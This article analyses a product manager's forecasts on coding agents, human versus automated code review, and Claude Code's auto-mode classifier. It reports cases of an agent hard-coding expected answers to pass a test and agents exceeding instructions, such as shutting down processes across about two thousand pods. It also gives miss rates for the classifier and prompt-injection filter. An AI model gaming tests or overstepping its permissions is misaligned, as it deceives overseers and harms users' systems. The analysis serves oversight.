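# Cat Wu on how coding agents will change software engineering

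## Who is Cat Wu, and what are her forecasts based on?

Cat (Catherine) Wu is a product manager who led product work on Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, until 30 October 2026. She now leads product management for the core products of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps to complete a task. In talks, podcasts and an essay from 2025 and 2026, Wu described how her team built software with agents and how she thought the work would change. She expected engineers to hand tasks to several agents at once, agents to start some work unasked, and people to review less of the code. She also expected deciding what to build to matter more than writing the code.

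### What a coding agent does

Suppose customers of a web app complain that exporting a project gives them an empty file, but only when the project's name has a slash in it. An engineer opens a terminal (the text window in which programmers type commands), starts Claude Code and describes the complaint. Claude Code sends the description to one of Anthropic's Claude models, along with a list of tools the model can call to search, open and edit files and to run commands. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search for the word "export". Claude Code runs the search on the engineer's machine and sends back the results, and the model replies with another call, this time to open one of the files. After a few more turns, the model finds the line that turns the project's name into a file name. The export fails because the operating system treats the slash in that file name as the start of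 a new folder.

The agent now has to make a change. In a 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Claude Code*, Wu explained that the agent could always read files, but the user decided whether it could edit them or run tests. So the engineer sees the proposed edit with a permission prompt, which asks for her approval before the agent acts. She approves, and the agent swaps the slash for a dash, writes a test that exports a project named "2026/27", and runs it. The test fails because a second function builds the same file name separately. The agent fixes that function too, and the test passes.

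The agent then saves the change on a branch, a separate line of the code's history, and opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before it joins the main codebase. Automated tests run on it, and a colleague reads it. If the export code has a code owner, a person who must approve any change to that part of the codebase, the owner has to agree as well. Then someone merges it. A person needs to read the change because an agent can do what a request literally says without doing what the person wanted. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, gave the standard example in the same interview. Someone asks the model to make a test pass, and five minutes later it has written the expected answer straight into the code.

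By the middle of 2026, parts of this routine had changed at Anthropic. Auto mode, which the company opened to the public in March, sends the permission prompt to a second model, which checks whether the proposed action fits what the user asked for. Claude Tag, which followed in June, is a Claude agent that works in a team's channels on Slack, the workplace chat service. Several people can direct it, and it can start work unasked. In a conference interview that Simon Willison published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Wu gave the example of a team that tells Claude Tag to watch a channel for bug reports, open a pull request to fix each one, and alert the engineer who last touched that code. With such an instruction, nobody would need to type the first request about the empty export file.

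### From Scale AI to OpenAI

Wu started out as a programmer. She studied computer science at Princeton from 2013 to 2017 and then spent a year at YouTube, according to the journalist 王 (2026), in *刚刚，Claude Code产品一姐加入OpenAI*. AI Engineer's conference speaker profile, *Cat Wu*, describes her next three jobs. She was a product engineer at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, from 2018 to 2020. In 2020 and 2021 she was an engineering manager at Dagster Labs, which makes data pipeline software, and led the creation of its first commercial product. From October 2021 to August 2024 she was a partner at the venture capital firm Index Ventures. She kept programming there, building tools that scanned X for announcements of new companies and identified open-source projects that were gaining popularity.

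In August 2024 Wu joined an Anthropic team that connected model research with customers' needs. Claude Code, then a side project of Cherny's, was released to staff that autumn. Two years later, in a farewell post quoted by the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 in *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*, she recalled asking the small internal tool to build a reinforcement learning environment, a practice setting where a model attempts tasks and is trained towards higher scores. She steered the tool for tens of hours without writing a line by hand. It worked, and she joined the Claude Code team. Her March 2026 essay mentions hundreds of hours, but according to AI Engineer's summary, that total covers several projects, including dashboards of user feedback and evals (repeatable tests of how well a model or agent does a defined task).

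Wu gave a more modest account to Latent Space in 2025. She said she had been building charts with Claude Code and sending Cherny feedback when he asked whether she wanted to work on it. Cherny added that the team was looking for a product manager at the time and that he told his manager he wanted Wu.

The two versions are broadly consistent, and the episode explains her early conviction, but it is weak evidence about software work in general. It took tens of hours of steering, which is a lot. Much of what she built in those months was also internal tooling started from scratch, which is easier than working on an old codebase with paying customers. She said in the same interview that Claude Code was "really good" at that kind of task.

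In July 2025 Wu and Cherny left Anthropic for Cursor, a start-up with a competing AI coding tool, and returned after about two weeks, according to *OpenAI挖走Claude Code核心操盘手！前产品负责人Cat Wu正式加盟* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. By April 2026 she was head of product for both Claude Code and Cowork. When Cowork launched that January, Fortune (2026) described it as essentially a user-friendly version of Claude Code for people who do not program.

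Reports give different dates for her move to OpenAI because of time zones. Her last working day at Anthropic was Friday 30 October. She announced her departure on 3 November and her new job on 4 November, California time, which was 4 and 5 November in Beijing and Hong Kong. OpenAI confirmed the hire to Business Insider, and *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code负责人宣布加盟OpenAI* (凤凰网科技, 2026) relayed that report. She reports to the OpenAI executive Tibo Sottiaux, and works with Nick Turley on business products and Ashley Alexander on consumer products.

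### Her public statements

Agents improved so much between 2025 and late 2026 that a remark from one year can mislead in the next. In order of date, the main ones are:

- Spring 2025: the Latent Space interview with Cherny, on how Claude Code works and how Anthropic's staff use it.
- Later in 2025: a second joint interview with Cherny, on *AI & I*, the podcast of the media company Every.
- March 2026: "Product management on the AI exponential", an essay on Anthropic's Claude blog about planning products while the models underneath them keep improving.
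- Spring 2026: an appearance at AI Codecon, a conference run by the technical publisher O'Reilly.
- April 2026: Lenny's Podcast, with show notes in Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else*, on shipping features in days and on building products before the models can fully support them.
- May 2026: an interview with the technology news site TechCrunch.
- July 2026: the interview at the AI Engineer World's Fair, with her colleague Thariq Shihipar, which Willison published on 21 July.
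- September 2026: a post on Projects, a feature for running several agents in parallel. AI Engineer summarises her routine with it: assign a batch of tasks, move on, and ask later for one combined status update.
- November 2026: the two posts about leaving Anthropic and joining OpenAI.

### How far to trust her

Wu saw people rely heavily on a coding agent months before the public could try one like it. Use inside Anthropic rose so fast that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use the tool, as Cherny recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). In 2025 Wu's team also planned features around what it expected models to do well three months later, and in July 2026 she told Willison that her colleagues often met to discuss what the next generation of models would be able to do. This early view gives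 her an advantage in forecasting a model or two ahead, but it probably helps much less over five years, and little on questions like how fast a bank or a hospital will change its procedures.

Wu also drew on what she heard from others. By 2025 she had talked with many heads of engineering at customer companies, and by April 2026 she was interviewing hundreds of product managers. Starting in October 2024, she also ran an informal experiment, asking each new Claude model to add a table tool to Excalidraw, a drawing app. The early models failed, though each got further than the last. Opus 4 succeeded occasionally, and by Opus 4.6 the team felt comfortable trying the task live in front of professional developers, according to AI Engineer. Because the task stayed the same, the experiment is better evidence of progress than a general impression. But it covers only one task, which she chose, and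 the team's comfort with a live demo doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

She was fairly open about limits on stage in July. Asked what Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, could not do, she said that its spacing might be off and its interfaces were not yet delightful. She also admitted that her team lacked "complete confidence" that a change to Claude Code's standing instructions would improve results. She was less careful at first about auto mode, saying the team had mitigated "pretty much" every attack. After Willison called that a big claim, she said that auto mode does not catch everything, but maintained that it was far safer than an average human reviewer for the main risks and promised to publish the tests behind that view. Because she added the qualification only when challenged, there is good reason to read full transcripts of her remarks and to be wary of headlines and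 show notes.

Wu also had a commercial interest in her forecasts. Claude Code's revenue was running at more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, over twice the rate at the start of that year, according to Anthropic figures that 快科技 reported. Wu's job was to make the product more attractive, and an engineering manager who believes that agents will soon do most of the implementation has a reason to buy it. In the spring of 2025 customers paid for the text the model processed, about $6 a day per active user by Wu's figure, so a forecast of agents that run for longer and in greater numbers was also a forecast of larger bills. Staff had a stake in the company's value as well. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, expected many of them to become millionaires. Wu's new employer, OpenAI, also sells coding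 agents, so she still has a commercial interest in their success.

Most of Wu's examples come from Anthropic, a harder problem that would remain even if she had nothing to sell. Staff there used Claude Code for free. Most of their Slack channels were open to the whole company, which gives Claude Tag far more to search than it would have in a firm that keeps its discussions private. When Wu's colleagues wanted something the product couldn't do, they changed the product, which customers can't do. They also released new features only after enough people inside Anthropic had kept using them, so the tool they praised had been adapted to their own needs.

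Fortune (2026) raised a similar doubt in June about the company's success stories. Anthropic had published an eightfold productivity gain, which the company itself called "almost certainly an overstatement" because counting lines of code rewards volume. The magazine also urged caution about the example of Jarred Sumner, an elite developer who used agents on Bun, an open-source JavaScript tool that he had created and knew better than anyone. A few weeks later Shihipar, sitting beside Wu, presented Sumner's rewrite of Bun as a model of ambition. Such cases are good evidence of what experts can get out of agents on code they know thoroughly, but little evidence of what an average team with an inherited codebase and a budget can expect.

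### Reports, advice and forecasts

Wu moves quickly between describing her team, telling others what to do and predicting, often within a single answer. She was describing her team when she told Willison that Claude Tag landed 65% of its pull requests, a figure that anyone with the team's records could check. When he asked, she clarified that she meant only her product engineering team, not all of Anthropic. The figure doesn't measure how large or difficult those changes were, or what share an agent would land elsewhere.

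She also urged the engineers in the audience to develop business sense and product taste, her term for good judgement about what is worth building and whether the result is good enough to ship. This is advice, so it should be judged by whether it helps the people who follow it. It could help someone at a young company but do little for someone who maintains a payment system. Wu made a similar exception for infrastructure, where she said the details still need heavy attention.

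Her forecasts are harder to identify, because she often phrases them as aims or as facts about the present. She said that her team was working towards code review that no longer required people to take part. Strictly, that is a goal for one company, and she gave no date. In the same conversation she said that the time from idea to working product had fallen from between six and twelve months to "maybe even a week". This is more plausibly a report about teams like hers, with an implied forecast that others will follow, than a fact about the whole industry.

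Wu made a cautious early prediction in 2025, when she told Latent Space that individual engineers would remain responsible for the code they merged and that Claude Code would not become an engineer in its own right, committing code by itself. About fifteen months later, an agent that could start work without being asked was landing most of her team's pull requests, and an automated reviewer did all the checking for changes to the product's outer layers. She had underestimated how soon engineers would step back, at least at Anthropic, which counts against the view that her forecasts are only salesmanship.

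## How much work will engineers hand to agents, and how soon?

Wu told Willison that in early 2025 she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often said no, asking whether Claude Code had checked particular files. One person watched one agent and could stop it at any step. The ways of working she has described since then all let the person watch less closely.

"Multi-Clauding", or running several Claude Code sessions at once, came first. The engineer still starts every session and answers the agent's questions, but she can give one agent instructions while another runs tests. She doesn't see most of the steps and checks a session mainly when it stops.

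Scheduled tasks, which Anthropic calls routines, meant engineers no longer had to start each job by hand. According to O'Reilly, Wu gave an example at AI Codecon in spring 2026. She had introduced a small bug in how Claude Code's automatic suggestions interacted with prompts. A colleague had set up a task that searched the team's feedback channel for feedback that nobody had answered within 24 hours and opened a pull request to address it. By the time Wu turned to her bug, his agent had fixed it. She found out only because her own agent, working on the same bug, came across the change.

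At the same event she pictured someone running five or six agent tasks in a side panel and monitoring them much as a senior engineer manages a queue of pull requests. She was talking about Cowork, so she expected people who don't program to work this way too. Claude Tag followed in June and Projects in September.

| Way of working | Who starts the work | Who steers it | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|---|
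| One session (early 2025) | The engineer | The engineer, at almost every step | Before each edit or command |
| Multi-Clauding (2025) | The engineer, once per session | The engineer, switching between sessions | When a session stops or asks a question |
| Routine (spring 2026) | A timer | Whoever wrote the instruction, in advance | When a pull request appears |
| Side panel (spring 2026) | The user, task by task | The user, moving between five or six tasks | When a task needs attention |
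| Claude Tag on a bug channel (June 2026) | A new bug report sets it off | Anyone in the channel | When Claude Tag alerts the engineer who last touched the code |
| Projects (September 2026) | The user, in a batch | The user, mainly through the original assignments | When the user asks for a status update |

With Projects, which came after Claude Tag, a person again assigns every task, so agents did not become steadily more independent. Projects saves effort on checking, because one update covers the whole batch of tasks.

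Engineers also keep the older methods. In July, Wu said that Claude Code was still best for "your most complex tasks", where the engineer goes back and forth with the agent, while Claude Tag suited work that nobody should have to start by hand, such as incoming bug reports about a feature. This division is sensible because it is usually easy to tell whether a bug has been fixed. In a complex task, the engineer often works out what she wants halfway through, so an agent working alone would have to guess.

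Many users told Wu about a habit she had not expected. Every night they plugged in their laptops, opened several sessions, locked the screen and directed the agents by phone from the couch. She said she had never felt the need, probably because her own coding tasks were "very easy." She started them from her phone and let them run in the cloud.

### What the 65% figure covers

Wu's most concrete evidence of delegation is that in July 2026, an internal version of Claude Tag was landing 65% of her product engineering team's pull requests (getting them into the main codebase).

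A count of pull requests gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new billing system. Suppose a team lands 100 in a week, 65 from an agent and 35 from engineers. If the agent's are all bug fixes that would each take a person ten minutes, and the others each take a day, the agent has done about 4% of the work. Wu gave no figures on size or value, so the real share could be much higher. Agents also make small fixes so easy that a team will request ones it would once have skipped, which raises the count without replacing any work engineers used to do.

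The human effort behind each change is just as unclear. In an example Wu gave, she asks Claude Tag for a first version of a feature and a recording of the result, a designer asks for adjustments, and an engineer finishes it. That change may well count towards the 65%, even though three people worked on it. The figure also includes both changes that someone requested and changes that Claude Tag started under a standing instruction.

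The other 35% wasn't necessarily written by hand, since O'Reilly put the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude Code at 90% that spring. The 65% reflects where the work happened, in a shared channel instead of one engineer's own session, more than how much of it AI did. The move to a shared channel is still a large change in how a team works, and Wu's team made it quickly.

### Agents that start work unasked

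In May 2026, Wu told TechCrunch at an Anthropic conference in San Francisco that proactivity was the "next big thing" for AI products, according to AI Directory. PixelMind AI's *Anthropic Product Lead Says Claude's Next Leap Is Anticipating What You Want* (2026) dates the interview to 13 May and gives her account in three phases. First, a user typed a prompt and the model replied. Then came routines. In the third phase, Claude "understands what you work on, and just sets up some of these automations", as quoted in NDTV's *In The Future, AI Will Anticipate Your Needs Before You Know Them*. She introduced this with "I think" and gave no deadline in the quoted remarks.

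Wu's forecast went further than what people usually meant by "proactive" at the time. Six days later, Anthropic ran a workshop on routines in London. In the workshop's description, *Stop babysitting your agents* (2026), Anthropic promised a "proactive teammate" that opens a pull request before the user has opened a laptop. But the workshop taught people to choose the trigger, context and steering for each routine themselves. Wu was predicting that Claude would make those choices, by noticing that someone does the same chore every Monday and offering to take it over.

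Claude Tag, launched the next month, needs fewer instructions because it responds to events as well as requests and remembers preferences for everyone in a channel. If a team says once that it wants outages debugged but not warnings, Claude Tag applies the rule to every later post. Wu also said that Anthropic trains Claude to make good assumptions when a user's instructions are vague. Still, in her own example a person has to tell Claude Tag to monitor the bug reports, and with Projects a person has to assign the batch.

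By November 2026 Anthropic had shipped agents that start a particular job without being asked each time, which is the easier half of the forecast. Neither product, as Wu described it, works out which automations a person needs. She set no date, so this doesn't make her wrong, but she can't yet claim the forecast as a success.

The harder part, getting agents to guess what people need, may take a while even with better models. To guess what someone needs, an agent has to see much of their work, which is more difficult in a company less open than Anthropic. A wrong guess also takes more work to fix than a wrong answer, because someone has to find the unwanted automation and switch it off.

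### Her case for speed

Wu planned on the assumption that "AI will just continue to get better". She said in the TechCrunch interview that Buteau collected that her team instilled this lesson in everyone. Her own evidence came from asking each new Claude model to add a table tool to Excalidraw.

Repeating the same request with each new model is useful because people tend to give better models harder work, so they keep seeing failures and underrate the improvement. But a single task stops being informative once models can do it, and it doesn't show how much harder a task the next model will manage. As a scale, Wu used the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in her March 2026 essay.

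METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

Wu cited a rise from 21 minutes to nearly 12 hours in 16 months. That is about a 34-fold increase, or one doubling every 3.1 months. Accounts of her argument also give the increase as 41-fold, which doesn't fit, because 41 times 21 minutes is about 14.4 hours.

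A correction probably explains the mismatch. The update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and fixed a statistical mistake in its measurements on 3 March. If the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.4 hours before the fix and 12 hours after it, the multiple comes from the old figure and the hours from the new one. The difference hardly matters for a forecast, since a 41-fold rise means a doubling every 3.0 months instead of every 3.1.

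The uncertainty around the 12 hours matters far more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the 21 minutes were exact, the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.1 months. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to estimate how long a human would take instead of measuring it.

Cotra, who works at METR, still took the result seriously. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and in January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She had no product to sell, so her judgment is useful added support for Wu's view of the pace.

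Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 also leave that view mostly intact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor changes the horizons but not the doubling time, because it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another.

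In the other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nearly all of the growth Wu cited is above 30 minutes, where each doubling reflects a real gain in capability.

In May 2026, soon after Wu wrote, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A doubling every 3.1 months would have taken the horizon past 100 hours by December, too long for those tasks to confirm.

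In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that exponential progress continues on some tasks but that results are weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evals, its staff considered none of the evals useful. Models had still improved at this task, with newer ones such as Opus 5.5 reaching "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

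### Why a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean 12 hours unattended

According to METR, the hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a person would need for a task, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The figure therefore doesn't mean that an engineer can leave an agent alone until the next day.

More importantly, 50% is a poor success rate for unsupervised work. An engineer who assigns four tasks as long as the horizon should expect two to fail. If the failures are independent, all four succeed only one time in 16.

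Running a failed task again may not help. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of roughly that length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer can't tell from a task's length which group it belongs to.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can test whether it was done successfully. The people METR timed had little background on the tasks. Someone who has worked on a codebase for years would often finish sooner, so METR thinks of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when their work was assessed as a whole.

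Whether a task is safe to leave unattended therefore depends less on its length than on how quickly someone would notice a mistake and how easily they could undo it. A ten-hour prototype may be safe to leave overnight, even though a ten-minute change to a payment system needs supervision.

### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI, which Wu joined in November, released *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. It is the most useful test of her forecast because it uses tasks that employees wanted done. It estimates how often coding agents finished OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

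Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. If it had doubled every 3.1 months, it would have grown nearly fivefold, but these figures don't show whether it did. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned. If so, part of the rise reflects better-chosen tasks.

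Agents completed less than half of these half-day tasks unaided, even at a company with some of the strongest models in the world and staff who know how to use them. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

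Average success rates also hide wide differences between tasks. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models and serving them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second result as failing 75% of such tasks. This overstates the failures because the 75% includes tasks that agents finished with some help. The gap still supports the exception Wu made for infrastructure.

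OpenAI's researchers delegated heavily anyway. By mid-August their agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once, counting subagents launched by other agents. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though OpenAI said that a shift to more expensive models could account for some of the later growth. This fits Wu's forecast of many agents running in parallel. Delegating this much did not require agents that could work alone, because an attempt that fails half the time can still be worth making if it takes the researcher only a few minutes. The researchers kept high-level planning for themselves, and it made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

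Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applied a stricter standard of reliability by estimating the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He extended METR's measurements with scores from other benchmarks and got 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. He calculated that this was 133 times the figure implied by OpenAI's internal data, which would be about 12 minutes.

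Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Some of the tasks that researchers hand over may be impossible, an objection he addresses, and if more than one in five were, no agent could succeed on 80% of them, however short they were. But even if the true figure is ten times his 12 minutes, an engineer who needs an 80% success rate can hand over only about two hours of work at a time.

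## Who will check what the agents do?

Agents that often fail are still useful if someone can easily tell their good work from their bad. In most software teams, a colleague does this by reading the pull request. At AI Codecon in spring 2026, Wu said that Anthropic's engineers were producing roughly 200% more code than a year earlier, or three times as much. O'Reilly reported that reviewing it had become the main constraint. Anthropic had given the same growth figure on 9 March, in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), and said its customers complained that many pull requests were only skimmed.

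The volume has grown much faster since. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic said in its October stock-market filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which reported from an amended version. The two figures may measure different things. "Typical" suggests a median, but the later figure may be an average, which a few engineers running huge numbers of agents could raise a lot while barely changing the median.

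Claude's share of the code had less room to grow, since it had already passed 80% of the code merged into production by May. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the codebase. Wu's audience had already heard the 90% figure in the spring, probably because some counts were broader. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% when they included scripts and experimental code.

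Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity. When the count was eight times the 2024 level, the median researcher in an internal poll estimated only about four times the output. But lines of code are a reasonable measure of how much there is to read. Suppose an engineer spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024. Reading eight times as much code would take four hours a day, and reading 45 times as much would take 22.5 hours.

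### How automated review works

Anthropic's answer was Code Review, which it was running on nearly every internal pull request by March. It works in four steps:

1. When someone opens a pull request, five to ten agents start reading it in parallel. Large changes get more agents than trivial ones.
2. Each agent has a slightly different task and returns its findings separately.
3. The system checks the suspected bugs again to discard false alarms, and removes duplicates.
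4. It ranks what is left by severity, then posts one summary and a note beside each faulty line.

The agents also read code outside the change. In the earlier example of the empty export file, the fix replaced a slash in the project's name with a dash. One agent might notice that projects called "2026/27" and "2026-27" would now export to the same file name, so one could overwrite the other.

Wu's team plotted the number of agents and the thoroughness of the review against recall, the share of real bugs that the review finds. They chose a setting with very high recall because Wu thought teams that rely on automated review would want the most comprehensive version. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

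High recall usually brings more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. Anthropic says engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, though engineers may not bother to mark the bad findings they ignore. The figure also doesn't measure recall, since engineers can't mark bugs the review missed.

Wu gave two examples of bugs that Code Review caught. While a developer was reorganising the encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, it found an older bug nearby that silently wiped the stored encryption keys each time the system synchronised. It also caught a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken the login checks for one of Anthropic's services. The change's author said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem. The TrueNAS case is stronger evidence that automated review adds something, because the bug was already in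 the code and people had missed it.

Using several agents helps most when they make different mistakes. If five reviewers each catch half of all bugs, independently of one another, all five will miss a given bug one time in 32, so together they catch about 97%. If a tenth of bugs are invisible to every reviewer and each catches half of the rest, the five together catch about 87%, and even a hundred reviewers could not catch more than 90%.

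Giving the agents different tasks makes their mistakes less alike, but agents that run on the same model probably miss some of the same problems. If that model also wrote the code, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a bug when it reviews the code. Reviewers also can't find some faults by reading the code, such as a feature that works as written but isn't what the customer wanted.

### How human review is withdrawn

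In March, Anthropic told customers that Code Review would not approve pull requests, saying approval was "still a human call". By July, Wu told Willison, her team no longer had people review some changes to the outer layers of its products, though getting to that point had taken more than six months.

At first, people reviewed everything. The team then looked for files where automated review was "catching 100% of the issues" and stopped requiring a person to review changes to them. When something went wrong in production, engineers found the pull request that caused it and improved the automated reviewer to catch that kind of mistake. They also added the pull request to an eval, which they ran before changing the reviewer again. New models had to pass the same evals before they could replace old ones. Code owners still read every change to the core of each product. Claude Code's standing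 instructions have a code owner too, since a small change to them can alter how the agent behaves for everyone.

This is a sensible way to build trust and much better than dropping human review because a new model seems clever. According to the conference's summary of the talk, *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026), the 100% applied to particular files and did not mean the reviewer finds every defect.

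Even for those files, a perfect record could be luck. Suppose people have found 30 bugs in a group of files and the automated reviewer caught all 30. A reviewer that misses one bug in 20 would catch all 30 about 21% of the time. A team that checked 100 such groups with that reviewer and exempted the ones with perfect records would exempt about 21 by luck. Wu did not say how many bugs her team required before it exempted a file.

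A bigger problem is that the record covers only bugs that somebody noticed. While people review everything, they sometimes find bugs that the automated reviewer missed, which helps the team measure the reviewer's recall. Once they stop, the team learns about misses mainly from incidents. The TrueNAS bug wiped keys silently, and a security hole may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it. A clean record therefore becomes weaker evidence that such bugs are absent the longer a team goes without human review.

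One remedy is to have people keep reviewing a random sample of the exempt changes. Suppose they find 20 bugs in the sample and the automated reviewer finds 40, including 16 of the same bugs. The automated reviewer caught 80% of the bugs people found, so its 40 bugs are probably about 80% of a total of 50. Together they found 44, which leaves about six that both missed. The true number is higher if some bugs are hard for both people and models to detect. Wu didn't mention such a sample in July, but it would take little work compared with reviewing everything and would make her case much stronger.

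### Must engineers still understand the code?

At AI Codecon, a few months before she spoke to Willison, Wu said engineers still had to understand every line an agent wrote, because this was the only way to prevent "unknown security vulnerabilities" and respond quickly to incidents. O'Reilly's paraphrase added "for now" to the requirement. In July she said her team was trying to reach a world where "humans don't need to be in the loop".

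Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible. The first was a rule for the engineer who submits a change, while the second was a goal she gave in answer to a question about review by others. A team can stop having a second person review the code and still expect the author to know it.

Wu's team had already moved in that direction. For most pull requests, the human reviewer only skimmed for obvious problems and poor design, and assumed that automated review had checked whether the code worked. The author was responsible for the whole change, including any bugs that appeared after release, and was not supposed to rely on colleagues to catch mistakes. Otherwise, Wu said, senior engineers would be "drowning in AI-generated stuff" without knowing how well anyone had tested it.

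Making authors responsible is a good rule when a person has asked for the change and steered the agent. It is harder to apply when Claude Tag starts the work itself and alerts the engineer who last touched the code. She may have had nothing to do with the new change, but she must either study it or take responsibility for something she hasn't read.

Her two positions are also hard to combine in practice. Better automated review would reduce security holes, which addresses half of her reason for understanding every line. It would help much less with the other half, because an engineer called at night to fix a failing service still needs to know how it works. An agent could explain the code, but the engineer would then be relying on the agent during a failure it may have caused. And if the 45-fold figure is roughly representative, engineers can't be reading all of their code closely. So the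 spring rule has probably weakened already, whether or not anyone has withdrawn it.

### Auto mode

Code review happens after the agent has done its work, when the agent may already have deleted shared files or sent private data to an outside website. Reading the code won't undo that. Permission prompts are supposed to stop such actions, and auto mode sends those prompts to a second model instead of the user.

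Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that reading files and editing them within the project need no check, because engineers can easily reverse an edit. For riskier actions, such as running most commands or contacting a website, a classifier (a model that decides whether to allow or block them) first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before making a final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A separate filter looks for prompt injection, instructions that an attacker has hidden in something the agent reads.

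If a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches from the team's shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user starts getting permission prompts again.

Such overreach does happen. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs), and auto mode stopped it. OpenAI also disclosed cases in 2026 where its agents exceeded their instructions.

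Wu had promised Willison evals to back her claim that auto mode, though imperfect, beats the average human reviewer on prompt injection and data theft. They came out on 7 August, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Together with the earlier article, they give these error rates:

| Test | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
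| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company | 12% before fixes, 7% after |

The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in the earlier tests. The 17% is the most worrying number because it comes from real work, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

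Anthropic had paid testers work on coding tasks and, for each tester, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, though, and might have been more careful with their own files.

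The detailed counts show that an average human check on top of auto mode would have added almost nothing. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers caught six of those. They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which is the same problem as with bugs that every reviewer misses.

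The prompt injection results reveal little about auto mode, because nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. Even with the safeguards off, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

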